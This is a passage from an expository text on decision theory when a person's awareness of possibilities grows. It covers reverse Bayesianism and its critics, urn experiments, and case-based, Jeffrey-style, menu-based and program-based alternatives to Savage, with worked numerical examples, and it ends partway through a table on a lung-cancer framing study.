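In general, *c* consequences and *a* acts give *c*ᵃ conceivable states. A new consequence expands the list by adding states to the old ones. If the patron realizes that a ship might find an unknown continent, she has three consequences and 3² = 9 states, five of them new. A new act refines the list by splitting the old states. If she instead hears of a northern route, she has three acts and 2³ = 8 states, because each of the old four splits in two depending on whether a ship sent north would reach India.

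She may also believe that some conceivable states are impossible, such as those where a ship sent round Africa finds the continent. New evidence can lead her to take them seriously. Karni and Vierø describe French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease, but had not conceived that the bowls could contribute to the disease. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero, so Karni and Vierø treat the discovery of such a link much like the discovery of a new state.

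### Keeping the old odds

Karni and Vierø assume that the person maximizes expected utility at each stage, in Anscombe and Aumann's version of the theory. They add axioms that connect her preferences before and after a discovery.

One of these, invariant risk preferences, concerns lotteries with known odds. If the patron preferred 50 gold coins to an even chance of 100 before she thought of the continent, she still does afterwards. Her utilities for the old consequences can therefore stay the same.

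The axiom that fixes the odds is awareness consistency. If two acts have the same consequence as each other in every new state, her preference between them must be the same as it was before the discovery, when she considered only the old states. This is much like Savage's sure-thing principle, but it applies across a change in the list of states.

To see what follows, let π be her old probabilities and π\* her new ones. Before the discovery, she likes *f* at least as much as *g* when

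Σ π(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*)) ≥ Σ π(*s*) · *u*(*g*(*s*)),

where the sums run over the old states. Afterwards, the terms for the new states are equal on both sides and cancel, which leaves the same inequality with π\* in place of π. By awareness consistency, the two inequalities must agree for every such pair of acts. Only one set of probabilities for the old states can represent these preferences, so each π\*(*s*) must be the same multiple of π(*s*). If the new states get a total probability of δ, then

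π\*(*s*) = (1 − δ) · π(*s*).

Suppose the patron can only send a ship west, and that she gives India a probability of 0.6 and failure 0.4.

| Result of the voyage | Before | If the continent gets 0.1 | If the continent gets 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.3 |
| Failure | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.2 |
| Unknown continent | not on the list | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The odds of India to failure are 3 to 2 in every column. Karni and Vierø call this "reverse Bayesianism". If the patron later learns that there is no continent to find, she uses Bayes' rule to divide 0.54 and 0.36 by 0.9, which gives her original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

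Now suppose she moved to 0.45 for India, 0.45 for failure and 0.1 for the continent. One ticket pays 40 coins if the ship reaches India, and another pays 55 if it fails. If each coin has a utility of 1, the tickets were at first worth 24 and 22 to her, so she preferred the first. Now they are worth 18 and 24.75, so she prefers the second. Neither ticket pays anything if the ship finds the continent, so the new possibility alone seems to give her no reason to switch. With 0.54 for India and 0.36 for failure, they would be worth 21.6 and 19.8, and she would still prefer the first.

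When a new act splits an old state into parts, the probabilities of the parts add up to the probability of the old state. In one of Schipper's illustrations, a person gives one state a probability of 2/3 and another 1/3. She then thinks of a further question, which splits each state in two. She gives the parts of the first state probabilities of 1/2 and 1/6, which add up to 2/3, and the parts of the second 1/6 each, which add up to 1/3. Karni and Vierø contrast this with a 2010 theory of framing by David Ahn and Haluk Ergin, in which the total probability of an event's parts can be larger or smaller than the event's probability when the person considers it as a whole.

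### The size of the new share

Reverse Bayesianism does not determine δ. Karni and Vierø grant that this may look like a serious limitation, but reply that Savage's theory doesn't determine a person's prior either. In both cases one can find the missing probabilities from the person's preferences.

The comparison is fair if the aim is to describe someone whose preferences are already settled. It is less helpful to someone who is still making up her mind. Suppose reaching India is worth 10 to the patron, failure −8 and staying in port 0. With her old probabilities, the voyage is worth 6 − 3.2 = 2.8, so she should send the ship. Now suppose finding a hostile continent would be worth −20. The voyage is then worth

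2.8 · (1 − δ) − 20δ,

which is positive only if δ is below about 0.12. If she gives the continent 0.1, the ship should sail, and if she gives it 0.2, it should not. Fixed odds between India and failure cannot settle this, because staying in port and sailing have different consequences in the new state.

A discovery may also rule out a state on the old list. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalized the theory to allow this. Suppose three old states have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a discovery adds a state with probability 0.1 and shows the third old state to be impossible. If the other two old states keep their odds of 5 to 3, their probabilities become 0.5625 and 0.3375. In another extension, Karni and Vierø (2016) let a person anticipate discoveries that she cannot yet describe, which requires her to assign a number to something she has not conceived.

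### Savage's theorem under changing awareness

Karni and Vierø, like Anscombe and Aumann, rely on lotteries with known odds. Dietrich follows Savage in doing without them, and he lets the list of outcomes change as freely as the list of states. In his theory, a person has a list of states and a list of outcomes at each level of awareness, and either list may be coarse or incomplete. Six axioms imply that she maximizes expected utility at every level and that her utilities and probabilities follow three rules when they change from one level to another.

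- R1: the utilities of outcomes that appear on both lists change by an increasing affine transformation, *u*′ = *au* + *b* with *a* > 0.
- R2: the probabilities of events that appear on both lists change in proportion.
- R3: enough events have a probability that never changes.

R2 is close to reverse Bayesianism. When the planner adds a tsunami to his list, the odds of a storm relative to an earthquake stay the same. If he only splits the tsunami by direction, the list covers the same possibilities as before and their total probability is still 1, so the probabilities of the old events don't change.

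A coin toss illustrates R3. Suppose the patron's states also specify how a fair coin lands. When she gives the continent a probability of 0.1, the probability of "India and heads" falls from 0.3 to 0.27 and that of "failure and heads" from 0.2 to 0.18. But heads now includes half of the new possibility, so its total probability is 0.27 + 0.18 + 0.05 = 0.5, as before. Dietrich's theory uses events of this kind where Savage's uses the small pieces into which P6 divides the states. If awareness never changes, Dietrich's axioms reduce to Savage's, but in general Dietrich's theory allows finite lists of states.

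Under R1, utilities of 5, 4 and −1 could become 11, 9 and −1. Between two levels of awareness, this is a mere change of scale. But Dietrich notes that one cannot always choose the scales so that old outcomes keep the same utility throughout. A simple case shows how this can happen:

- Levels 1 and 2 share only the outcomes *a* and *b*, and at level 1 the gap between them equals the gap between *e* and *f*.
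- Levels 2 and 3 share only *c* and *d*, and at level 2 the gap between them equals the gap between *a* and *b*.
- Levels 1 and 3 share only *e* and *f*, and at level 3 the gap between *c* and *d* is twice the gap between *e* and *f*.

Every pair of levels satisfies R1, but no single scale fits all three. So how much one improvement matters compared with another can depend on what else the person is aware of.

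The rules apply only to states and outcomes that remain after the change. If the cook realizes that her omelet could be salty or bland, "omelet" is no longer one of her outcomes, and R1 does not constrain how the two new outcomes compare with the old one. Dietrich gives an example in which a person's concepts change so much that only one state and no outcome remain, so neither R1 nor R2 imposes any constraint. The theory thus gives the least guidance when a person's concepts change the most. It also takes each level of awareness as given, without explaining how a person gets from one to the next.

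### Which odds are the old odds?

The philosopher Richard Bradley considers ordinary Bayesian theory essentially correct for someone who is aware of every relevant possibility and has a precise opinion about each. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (Bradley, 2015), he tries to give a theory for people who don't meet these conditions, and he denies that rationality requires meeting them. He endorses a general form of reverse Bayesianism. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that this form fails and that no plausible restriction of it gives the right results.

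A murder case can show the difficulty. A detective gives the butler a probability of 0.6 of being the murderer and the gardener 0.4. She believes the gardener is the only person who works outdoors, so for her "the gardener did it" and "someone who works outdoors did it" are the same event. Then she realizes the house may also have a gamekeeper, and she gives him a probability of 0.1.

| | Before | Keeping the odds of butler to gardener | Keeping the odds of butler to outdoor staff |
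|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.6 |
| Gardener | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.3 |
| Gamekeeper | not on the list | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Outdoor staff in total | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.4 |

Both pairs of odds were 3 to 2. She cannot keep both unless she gives the gamekeeper no probability at all.

Which pair she should keep depends on why she had those probabilities. If she suspected the gardener because he had quarrelled with the victim, the second column is reasonable, since the gamekeeper is a further suspect and her list expands. If she had found muddy footprints that pointed to someone from outdoors, the third column makes more sense, because the gamekeeper now shares a suspicion that used to fall on the gardener alone, and a state on her list splits. The same thought occurs to her in both cases, so the discovery alone does not determine whether it is an expansion or a refinement.

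Mahtani concludes that we have to consider a person's dispositional attitudes towards propositions she is not yet aware of. The detective with the footprints was already disposed to suspect any outdoor worker, although she had only thought of one. This seems right, but it makes the rule much less appealing. She was supposed to be able to use the rule to work out what to believe now from the probabilities she already had, but two detectives with identical probabilities may have different dispositions.

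### When the discovery is itself evidence

Schipper lists the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, along with Mahtani, among the critics of reverse Bayesianism. Steele and Stefánsson have raised another kind of counterexample, in which the new thought changes how a person understands the old possibilities.

The detective had taken for granted that the garden gate was locked. If it was unlocked, a passing burglar could have come in, which had not occurred to her. But the gardener, who has no key to the house, could also have come in. Suppose she now thinks there is an even chance that the gate was unlocked.

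| | Before | If the gate was locked | If it was unlocked | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Gardener | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Burglar | not on the list | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Reverse Bayesianism would give 0.54, 0.36 and 0.1. Her own figures look more sensible, because the thought that led her to add the burglar to the list also counts against the gardener's innocence. She has not inspected the gate or spoken to a witness, so she has no new fact to which she could apply Bayes' rule.

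A defender can answer that her old state was really "the butler did it and the gate was locked". That state now has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and "the gardener did it and the gate was locked" has 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The odds between these two are still 3 to 2, so she has not violated the rule. But she wants to know whether to suspect the butler or the gardener, and the rule now applies only on the assumption that the gate was locked. One could also rescue the rule from almost any counterexample by redescribing the person's old states to include whatever she had taken for granted.

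Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes a more systematic version of this idea, with two stages. The person first revises her awareness by working out how her new possibilities relate to her old ones, and then extends her beliefs to the new list. Roussos argues that Mahtani's cases show that stating a rule such as reverse Bayesianism for the second stage requires a theory of the first. In the gamekeeper case, the detective would first settle whether her probability of 0.4 belonged to the gardener or to the outdoor staff, and that would determine which odds she has to keep.

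De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends ordinary Bayesianism instead. On her view, all growth in awareness is refinement, an increase in a person's ability to tell possibilities apart. If so, old events never lose probability to new ones, and Bayesianism doesn't need amending. The detective always thought that somebody did it, and she has learned to distinguish more ways in which that could be true. De Canson must then explain how the old list of states covered the burglar before anyone had thought of him, which is the problem of the catch-all state.

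Bradley returned to belief change under growing awareness in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions* (Bradley, 2022), which replies to several critics of his book. One answer that fits the book is that its principles require only consistency and leave the decision maker free to describe her problem as she sees fit. Reverse Bayesianism would then require her to keep the odds she still has reason to accept. Few people would object to that, but it is a weak constraint, since the hard part is identifying those odds.

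### A little doubt about the prior

Schipper also worries that a person who discovers that her list of states was defective may doubt the odds she based on it. He thinks reverse Bayesianism is more plausible for ordinary discoveries than for what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences.

To show how fragile the rule can be, Schipper considers someone who is unsure which prior is right and adopts the one she finds most probable. Suppose she is 99 per cent confident in a prior that gives a state and its negation 1/2 each, and 1 per cent confident in one that gives them 2/3 and 1/3. She adopts the first, then thinks of a further question, which splits both states.

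Reverse Bayesianism allows many ways of dividing the old probabilities among the parts. Suppose she considers 100 ways of extending the first prior and only one way of extending the second. If she spreads her 99 per cent confidence in the first prior evenly, each of its extensions gets 0.99 per cent, while the extension of the second gets 1 per cent. She therefore adopts the extension of the second, which now has the most confidence, and her odds change from 1:1 to 2:1, even though she has applied reverse Bayesianism to each prior and to her confidence in them.

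The example depends on her adopting a single winning prior. If she had averaged the priors, the state would have had a probability of 0.99 × 1/2 + 0.01 × 2/3 ≈ 0.502 both before and after, and her odds would not have changed. It is hard to see why someone should change her mind about an old question merely because a new one has more possible answers. Schipper presents the procedure as both a possible criticism of reverse Bayesianism and a generalization of it. He still expects the rule to become more useful, because it lets economists compare people who are aware of different things.

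### Pouring one urn into another

Becker and colleagues tested whether people keep the old odds. Their first experiment had 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe. An urn contained 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190, but the participants were not told this. They watched 20 draws and then estimated the probability of each prize, with payments that rewarded honest estimates. The experimenters then brought out a second urn, which had been hidden, and drew one ball to show a new prize, worth 15 tokens in some sessions and 375 in others. They poured all 15 of its balls into the first urn and asked the participants for new estimates.

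The correct probabilities of the two old prizes fall from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.32 and 0.48, so the odds stay at 2 to 3. To avoid deceiving anyone, the experimenters used two versions. In one, they said that the first urn held "two and only two prizes", and the surprise did not affect the payment for that urn. In the other, the surprise did affect that payment, but they had warned participants that new balls might be added.

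| Version and new prize | Participants | Kept exactly the same odds | Bayes factor for no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, 15 tokens | 75 | 23 | 14.8 |
| No warning, 375 tokens | 75 | 12 | 6.6 |
| Warning, 15 tokens | 93 | 23 | 9.7 |
| Warning, 375 tokens | 100 | 10 | 16.4 |

The Bayes factor measures how much better the results fit no average change in the ratio than some change, and Becker and colleagues count anything above 3 as strong evidence. People did revise their estimates, lowering those for the old prizes by about 8 to 14 percentage points on average. Only about a fifth kept the ratio exactly the same, but most of the others changed it only slightly, and in three of the four groups the changes had no consistent direction. In the fourth group, which had a warning and the high prize, 61 people moved the ratio one way and 29 the other. A standard test rejected the hypothesis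 of no change in that group, although the changes were small.

Before the surprise, 327 of the 344 participants, including nearly everyone who had been warned, gave probability estimates that added up to exactly 1, which left none for a prize they had not seen. Yet those with a warning asked for about 24 to 28 tokens more than those without one to sell their chance at a prize from the first urn. Becker and colleagues suggest that hope outweighed fear, but add that people tend to ask higher selling prices for more uncertain prospects.

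In a second experiment, 174 students at Warwick Business School drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns. After every draw they estimated the probability of each colour seen so far and of any other colour. Becker and colleagues again found no significant departure from reverse Bayesianism after correcting for the number of tests. But when a new colour appeared, the students gave a higher total probability to that colour and any further ones than they had just given to "any other colour". This resembles the pattern Ahn and Ergin's theory allows, in which an event gains probability when someone describes it in more detail. About a third of the students still expected another colour after the thirtieth draw.

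These experiments show that people can follow the rule when it is clearly correct. Pouring new balls into an urn doesn't affect the old ones, so anyone who changes the odds between the old prizes has made a mistake. The murder case is different, because the thought of the gate is relevant to suspects who were already on the list. The published version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), adds a situation closer to the murder case, in which the surprise might mean that the old world has been replaced. Participants in that situation eventually abandoned their earlier model for a completely different one. People therefore seem to keep the odds when they think the old world is still there, as the critics would expect.

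### Translating the old list into the new one

All of these theories require some old events to appear on the new list. In *Do You Know What I Mean?*, Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2026) ask what happens when old and new events don't match exactly. They replace the list of states with a language, that is, a set of statements with logical relations between them. Their theory covers two people who describe the world differently, or one person whose awareness changes over time.

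In their example, 100 yuan is worth 15 dollars. One person describes the price of oil in steps of 10 dollars, and another in steps of 100 yuan. The second person says that the price is between 500 and 700 yuan, or 75 to 105 dollars. The first has no statement with exactly that meaning. Her closest narrower statement is "80 to 100 dollars", which guarantees that the second person's statement is true. Her closest wider statement is "70 to 110 dollars", which is true whenever the second person's statement is.

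If she gives the four ranges from 70 to 110 dollars probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the inner translation has a probability of 0.4 and the outer one 0.7, so she can say only that the probability of the yuan statement lies between these two numbers. They are a lower and an upper probability, like those of Binmore's Martian, but here they come from a difference in vocabulary. Statements that translate exactly, as "60 to 90 dollars" does into "400 to 600 yuan", make up what Guerdjikova and colleagues call the common language.

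Sometimes there is no outer translation. Oil prices, for example, briefly fell below zero early in the Covid pandemic. If the second person allows for negative prices and the first does not, his statement "below 200 yuan" includes them, and no statement of hers is broad enough to cover them. She can only use a placeholder that stands for everything she can describe and possibly more, and she cannot divide the unknown part.

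Guerdjikova and colleagues prove that translations satisfying their conditions exist exactly when both languages describe parts of a single joint list of states. If one language can express everything the other can and more, the common language is the less expressive of the two. A person whose list only becomes finer can therefore keep every old probability. If her new concepts cut across her old ones, as yuan cut across dollars, she can keep old odds only between events in the common language, and has only bounds for many of the others.

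## Choosing without a given list of states

A list of states is complete if each state determines what every available act would lead to. Karni and Vierø's construction guarantees this because each of their states assigns a consequence to every act. Savage instead defines an act as a function from states to consequences. Using both definitions produces a very large number of acts.

Suppose a woman has an appointment across town, can take a bus or walk, and cares only about whether she arrives on time. There are four states: both the bus and walking would get her there on time, only the bus would, only walking would, or neither would. Savage counts every way of assigning "on time" or "late" to the four states as an act, so there are 2⁴ = 16 acts. Here are five of them.

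| Act | Both would work | Only the bus would | Only walking would | Neither would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | on time | on time | late | late |
| Walk | on time | late | on time | late |
| Be on time regardless | on time | on time | on time | on time |
| Be on time if exactly one would work | late | on time | on time | late |
| Do the reverse of the bus | late | late | on time | on time |

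She can perform only the first two. If she could also take a taxi, and cared whether she was early, slightly late or very late, there would be 3³ = 27 states and 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987 acts. She could perform only three of those acts.

### Preferences that nobody can observe

Savage's theorem requires her to rank all of these acts. Sixteen acts make 120 pairs, and someone who watches her board the bus learns her preference between the two acts in just one pair. In the larger example there are about 2.9 × 10²⁵ pairs, and she could face only three of them. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that most of the choices assumed in Savage's theory cannot be observed, even in principle.

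One can sometimes avoid this problem by using bets. A friend could ride the bus while the woman walks, and they could then settle a bet on which state was true. But nobody can settle a similar bet about Mary's two jobs, because she will take only one.

Another of Ellsberg's experiments has the same problem. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on either colour from the first urn than on either colour from the second. Showing that they violate P2 requires constructing states that specify a draw from each urn, although only one draw will take place. This again gives four states and 16 acts, but only four of these acts are available to choose from.

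The bets "black from the first urn" and "red from the second" have the same result whenever the two balls differ in colour. Swapping wins and losses in those cases turns the first bet into "black from the second urn" and the second into "red from the first". Under P2, someone who preferred the first bet should still prefer it after the change, and so should now favour the unknown urn. Gilboa and colleagues find P2 less compelling here than in the experiment with one urn, because nobody will ever know whether the two balls would have differed, whereas the shared event in the earlier experiment was a yellow ball, which anyone could see.

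An economist can also choose the states after seeing what a person does. If the woman takes the bus on Monday and walks on Tuesday, he can say that her probabilities changed overnight, or that a bus ride on Tuesday is a different consequence from one on Monday. The claim that rational people satisfy Savage's axioms then means only that they satisfy them for some list of states. Gilboa and colleagues call this claim "quite weak, and perhaps vacuous".

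A defender can answer that the axioms are a standard for reflection, so it is enough for the woman to ask herself what she would choose. This works when she already has preferences. A driver who notices that she fastens her seat belt only on motorways can infer that she thinks accidents are more likely there. But Gilboa and colleagues also describe Bob, who must choose between a sure prize and a bet on a nuclear war in Asia within five years. He can't say which he prefers until he has thought about how likely war is. If he has to judge the probability first, he can't derive it from his preferences.

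Economists nevertheless became used to exhaustive lists of states. Gilboa and colleagues attribute much of this to John Harsanyi's papers of 1967 and 1968 on games in which players don't know each other's aims. Harsanyi treated uncertainty about whether an opponent is altruistic like uncertainty about her hand at poker. Any further uncertainty can be included in the description of a state in the same way. But if the states describe everything relevant, they also describe all the evidence that might have helped a person choose a prior, so she has to choose it as if she had no evidence.

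### Judging acts by similar cases

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who developed the maxmin theory, also proposed a theory with no states. In the case-based decision theory of Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), a person remembers past problems, what she did about them and how it turned out. She scores an act *a* by

*U*(*a*) = Σ *s*(*p*, *q*) · *u*(*r*).

Here *p* is her present problem, and the sum covers every remembered case in which she faced a problem *q*, chose *a* and got the result *r*. The number *s*(*p*, *q*) measures how similar the two problems are. According to the publisher's description of Gilboa and Schmeidler's book (2001), she need not know the possible states or outcomes, let alone have a table that connects them.

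Suppose it is a rainy Monday, and the woman with the appointment remembers three trips, which she rates out of 10.

| Remembered trip | What she did | Rating | Similarity to today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy weekday | took the bus | 3 | 0.8 |
| Dry weekday | took the bus | 9 | 0.5 |
| Rainy weekday | walked | 6 | 0.8 |

She measures utility relative to her aspiration level, the rating that would just satisfy her. If this level is 5, the bus scores 0.8 × (3 − 5) + 0.5 × (9 − 5) = 0.4, and walking scores 0.8 × (6 − 5) = 0.8. She has never taken a taxi, so the taxi scores 0.

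| Aspiration level | Bus | Walk | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | **1.7** | 1.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.4 | **0.8** | 0 |
| 7 | −2.2 | −0.8 | **0** |

With an aspiration level of 7, she tries the taxi because both familiar options have disappointed her. With a level of 4, she takes the bus, mainly because the scores are sums and she has taken it more often. If she averaged the ratings instead, still weighting them by similarity, walking would get 6 and the bus about 5.3.

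With a level of 4 or 5, she never finds out whether the taxi is better. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, acknowledge that a person who is satisfied with the options she knows won't try others. But in a 1993 working paper of the same name, they prove that she can learn to maximize expected utility if the same problem comes up often enough. She has to be realistic, keeping her aspiration level near the best average result she has had, and ambitious, starting with a high level or raising it now and then. Because the problem has to recur, this helps a commuter more than someone choosing a career.

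Giving every untried act a score of 0 also ignores what she knows about similar acts. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Act Similarity in CBDT*, point out that under this rule a buyer would be as likely to choose a house in an unfamiliar neighbourhood as one in a neighbourhood she knows. They solve this by taking into account the similarity between acts too. If the woman thinks a taxi would get stuck in the same traffic as a bus, she might count each bus trip at half weight when she scores the taxi. With an aspiration level of 7, the taxi then scores −1.1, which is worse than walking.

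It is harder to say where the similarity values 0.8 and 0.5 come from, since they seem no less arbitrary than a prior. The working paper *Case-Based Decision Theory* argues that one can derive similarity from a person's preferences, as Savage did with probability. *Utility in Case-Based Decision Theory* (Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker, 2002) gives two axiomatic derivations of a case-based rule.

Preferences can reveal similarity. Suppose that the rainy bus trip had rated 8 instead of 3, and the dry one 1 instead of 9. The first change adds 0.8 × 5 = 4 to the bus's score, and the second subtracts 0.5 × 8 = 4. If the woman finds the bus exactly as attractive as before, she reveals that the rainy trip counts 1.6 times as much as the dry one. But she has had only one past, so she has to say what she would choose if her trips had gone differently, whereas Savage's method requires her to choose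 among imaginary acts.

*A Graph-based Similarity Function for CBDT* (2021) represents problems as points in a connected network. It uses a condition from Gilboa and Schmeidler for similarity to be symmetric, so that *p* is as similar to *q* as *q* is to *p*. The condition applies to any three problems. Multiplying the similarity of the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first must give the same product as going in the opposite direction. This makes a decision maker's similarity judgments consistent with one another, but it doesn't determine how similar a dry weekday is to a rainy one.

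Case-based theory therefore uses similarities instead of probabilities. The woman needs far fewer numbers, only one for each trip she remembers. But her memory contains only things that have happened. A homeowner who has gone without flood insurance for twenty years, and had no flood, has only good results to add up. She can add other people's floods to her memory, but not a kind of disaster that nobody has yet experienced.

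### Ranking propositions

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey kept probabilities but stopped treating acts as functions. In his theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied axioms, a person ranks propositions, such as "I take the bus", "it rains" and "I arrive late". An act is a proposition that she can make true. As Bradley explains, Jeffrey objected that many of Savage's functions conflict with what a person believes about causes. For example, she may think she can arrange to arrive early if the traffic is light and late if it is heavy, but not the reverse.

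The value of an act *a* is

*V*(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) · *u*(*a*, *s*),

where P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of *s* given that she performs *a*. Bradley, from whom the example of the appointment comes, gives taking the bus a utility of −2 in heavy traffic and 1 in light traffic, and walking a utility of −1 in either. If heavy traffic has a probability of 0.5, the bus is worth −0.5, so she should take it.

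That calculation assumes that the traffic determines when the bus arrives. In Jeffrey's theory, she can drop this assumption and directly judge how likely each arrival time is. Suppose that being early is worth 1 to her, being slightly late −1 and being very late −2.

| | Early | Slightly late | Very late | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If she takes the bus | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| If she walks | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.1 |

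Each row adds up to 1, so she has to judge only four numbers. If each state had to specify how both acts would turn out, there would be nine states and eight numbers to judge. For instance, she would need the probability that the bus would have been early and she would have been very late on foot.

Jeffrey's theory also allows an act to change probabilities. Suppose a homeowner thinks that a fire, which would cost her 100, has a probability of 0.01. Insurance costs 0.5 and would reduce the loss to 40. If the probability of a fire stayed the same, insurance would lower her expected loss from 1 to 0.9. But if she knows that she would be careless once insured, and that this would double the risk, her expected loss with insurance is 0.5 + 0.02 × 40 = 1.3. Savage requires the probabilities of states to be independent of the act. He could meet this requirement with states that specify whether there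 would be a fire if she were insured and whether there would be one if she were not, but this would bring back the large lists of states and the imaginary acts.

Philosophers who favour causal decision theory object that P(*s* | *a*) reflects what an act is a sign of, when a person should care about what it brings about. People who already feel ill may be more likely to buy health insurance. If so, buying it is a sign of poor health, and Jeffrey's formula gives it a lower value for that reason, although insurance makes nobody ill. Jeffrey's defenders can reply that the buyer knows how she feels, and that once she takes this into account, she learns nothing more about her health from the purchase. Causal theorists instead replace P(*s* | *a*) with the probability that the act would bring about *s*, and keep the rest of the formula.

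Jeffrey's theory removes the imaginary acts but still requires probabilities. If "the village elects a left-handed mayor" is among the propositions, the person must have a probability for it and must rank it against the others by how good or bad it would be to learn that it is true. She doesn't have to imagine a bet on it.

Her ranking may also not determine her probabilities. Suppose she gives rain a probability of 0.4 and a value of −0.5, and dry weather a probability of 0.6 and a value of 1/3, so that the average is 0. Multiplying the probability of every proposition by 1 + *V*/2, where *V* is its value, and dividing its value by the same number gives rain a probability of 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 and dry weather a probability of 0.7. If she values nothing at −2 or below, the new probabilities and values rank all propositions as the old ones did. Two people can therefore have all the same preferences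 and still disagree about how likely rain is. In Savage's theory this is impossible if both of them satisfy the axioms and each consequence has the same utility in every state.

Bradley prefers Jeffrey's framework to Savage's because it puts fewer conditions on how people describe their decision problems. Savage needs each act to have a definite consequence in each state, which is easiest when consequences are described coarsely, but he also needs each consequence to be equally good in every state, which is easiest when they are described finely. Critics think Jeffrey's framework leaves out some features of a decision, so Bradley extends it to allow Savage's acts where they make sense.

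### Keeping options open

The economists David Kreps (1992) and Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini (2001) sought to infer a person's states from her choices between menus, which are sets of options from which she will choose later. Suppose the woman can buy a non-refundable bus ticket tonight, commit herself to walking by promising to meet a friend on the way, or leave the decision until morning. If she would pay something to leave it until morning, she must think her preference might change overnight.

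In theories of this kind, a menu *M* is worth

*V*(*M*) = Σ μ(*s*) · max over *x* in *M* of *u*(*x*, *s*).

Each subjective state *s* is a way her preferences might turn out, and μ(*s*) is its weight. The formula takes a maximum because she will choose from the menu once she knows what she wants. Suppose there are two states, tired and restless, with equal weights.

| Menu | Value if tired | Value if restless | Value tonight |
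|---|---|---|---|
| Bus only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Walk only | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Bus or walk | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

If she were certain to be tired, having both options would be worth no more than having the bus alone. She values having both options at 3.5 and having either one alone at 2, so explaining her choices requires at least two subjective states. If adding a taxi never raised the menu's value, she would have no subjective state in which the taxi was strictly best.

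Choices between menus are much easier to observe than the choices Savage requires, since people buy refundable tickets and three options make only seven menus. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini let the menus contain lotteries as well, which makes it possible to infer a unique set of subjective states.

The weights remain undetermined because the choices reveal only the products of weight and utility, as with the woman buying health insurance. So although the theory doesn't need a given list of states, it doesn't provide probabilities for the states it finds.

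Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, describe these theories as a way to deal with unforeseen contingencies. The main difficulty is that a person who has foreseen everything would choose in the same way. The woman may want to leave the decision until morning because she expects to be either tired or restless, or because she has a vague feeling that something might come up. The formula treats her the same in both cases. A defender can reply that the subjective states belong to the theorist's description and need not be in her mind. But her choices between menus must still be consistent, as if she had a complete list of her possible future preferences, and a vague feeling does little to help her make them so.

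The states also describe her preferences instead of the world. "Tired" makes the bus more attractive to her but gives no information about whether it will arrive.

### Acts as programs

People usually describe their options in words, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM". Blume and colleagues start from these descriptions. They assume a list of basic choices and a list of tests, which are yes-or-no questions about the world. A person can combine these into programs of the form "if *t*, then *a*, else *b*", where *t* is a test and *a* and *b* are choices or further programs. She ranks the programs, and Blume and colleagues derive both the states and the consequences from her ranking.

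With *n* basic tests, there are 2ⁿ complete sets of answers, which Blume and colleagues call atoms. Suppose the woman's tests are "the traffic report is bad" and "it is raining", and her basic choices are the bus and walking. A program assigns one of these choices to each of her four atoms, so there are 2⁴ = 16 programs that differ in their assignments. There were also 16 acts at the beginning, but she can carry out all of these programs if she can check the report and the weather first. For example, she could walk if exactly one of the two answers is yes and take the bus otherwise.

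Nobody can check some tests before choosing, such as Blume and colleagues' example "the economy will be strong next year". A program that depends on such a test is therefore as imaginary as many of Savage's acts.

Their main axiom, cancellation, resembles Dana Scott's condition for the bettor on five horses. Suppose two equally long lists of programs contain, for every atom, the same basic choices the same number of times. If every program on the first list except the last is at least as good as the program in the same position on the second, then the last program on the second list must be at least as good as the last program on the first.

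For example, suppose there is one test, whether the traffic report is bad.

| | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | if bad, walk, else take the bus | take the bus |
| Second pair | if bad, take the bus, else walk | walk |

Whatever the report says, each list contains one bus ride and one walk. So if the woman thinks that following the report is at least as good as always taking the bus, she must think that always walking is at least as good as doing the opposite of what the report suggests. This is reasonable because both judgments depend on whether walking is at least as good as the bus when the report is bad.

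Cancellation implies transitivity and a version of the sure-thing principle, but it is stronger than the two together. Blume and colleagues show this with a ranking of nine acts. In the appointment example, "bus/walk" means taking the bus if the report is bad and walking otherwise. Someone might prefer bus/walk to walk/bus, walk/taxi to taxi/walk, and taxi/bus to bus/taxi. A ranking with these preferences can satisfy both weaker conditions. But the preferences violate cancellation, because the three preferred acts include the bus, walking and the taxi once each for a bad report and once each for a good one, and so do the three less preferred acts.

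### Different words for the same thing

Because the theory works with descriptions, it can represent people who react differently to two descriptions of the same fact. Blume and colleagues give the example of a 1982 experiment in which Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some people read how many patients out of 100 would survive, and others read how many would die.

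| | Alive after treatment | Alive after one year | Alive after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 | 68 | 34 |
| Radiation | 100 | 77 | 22 |

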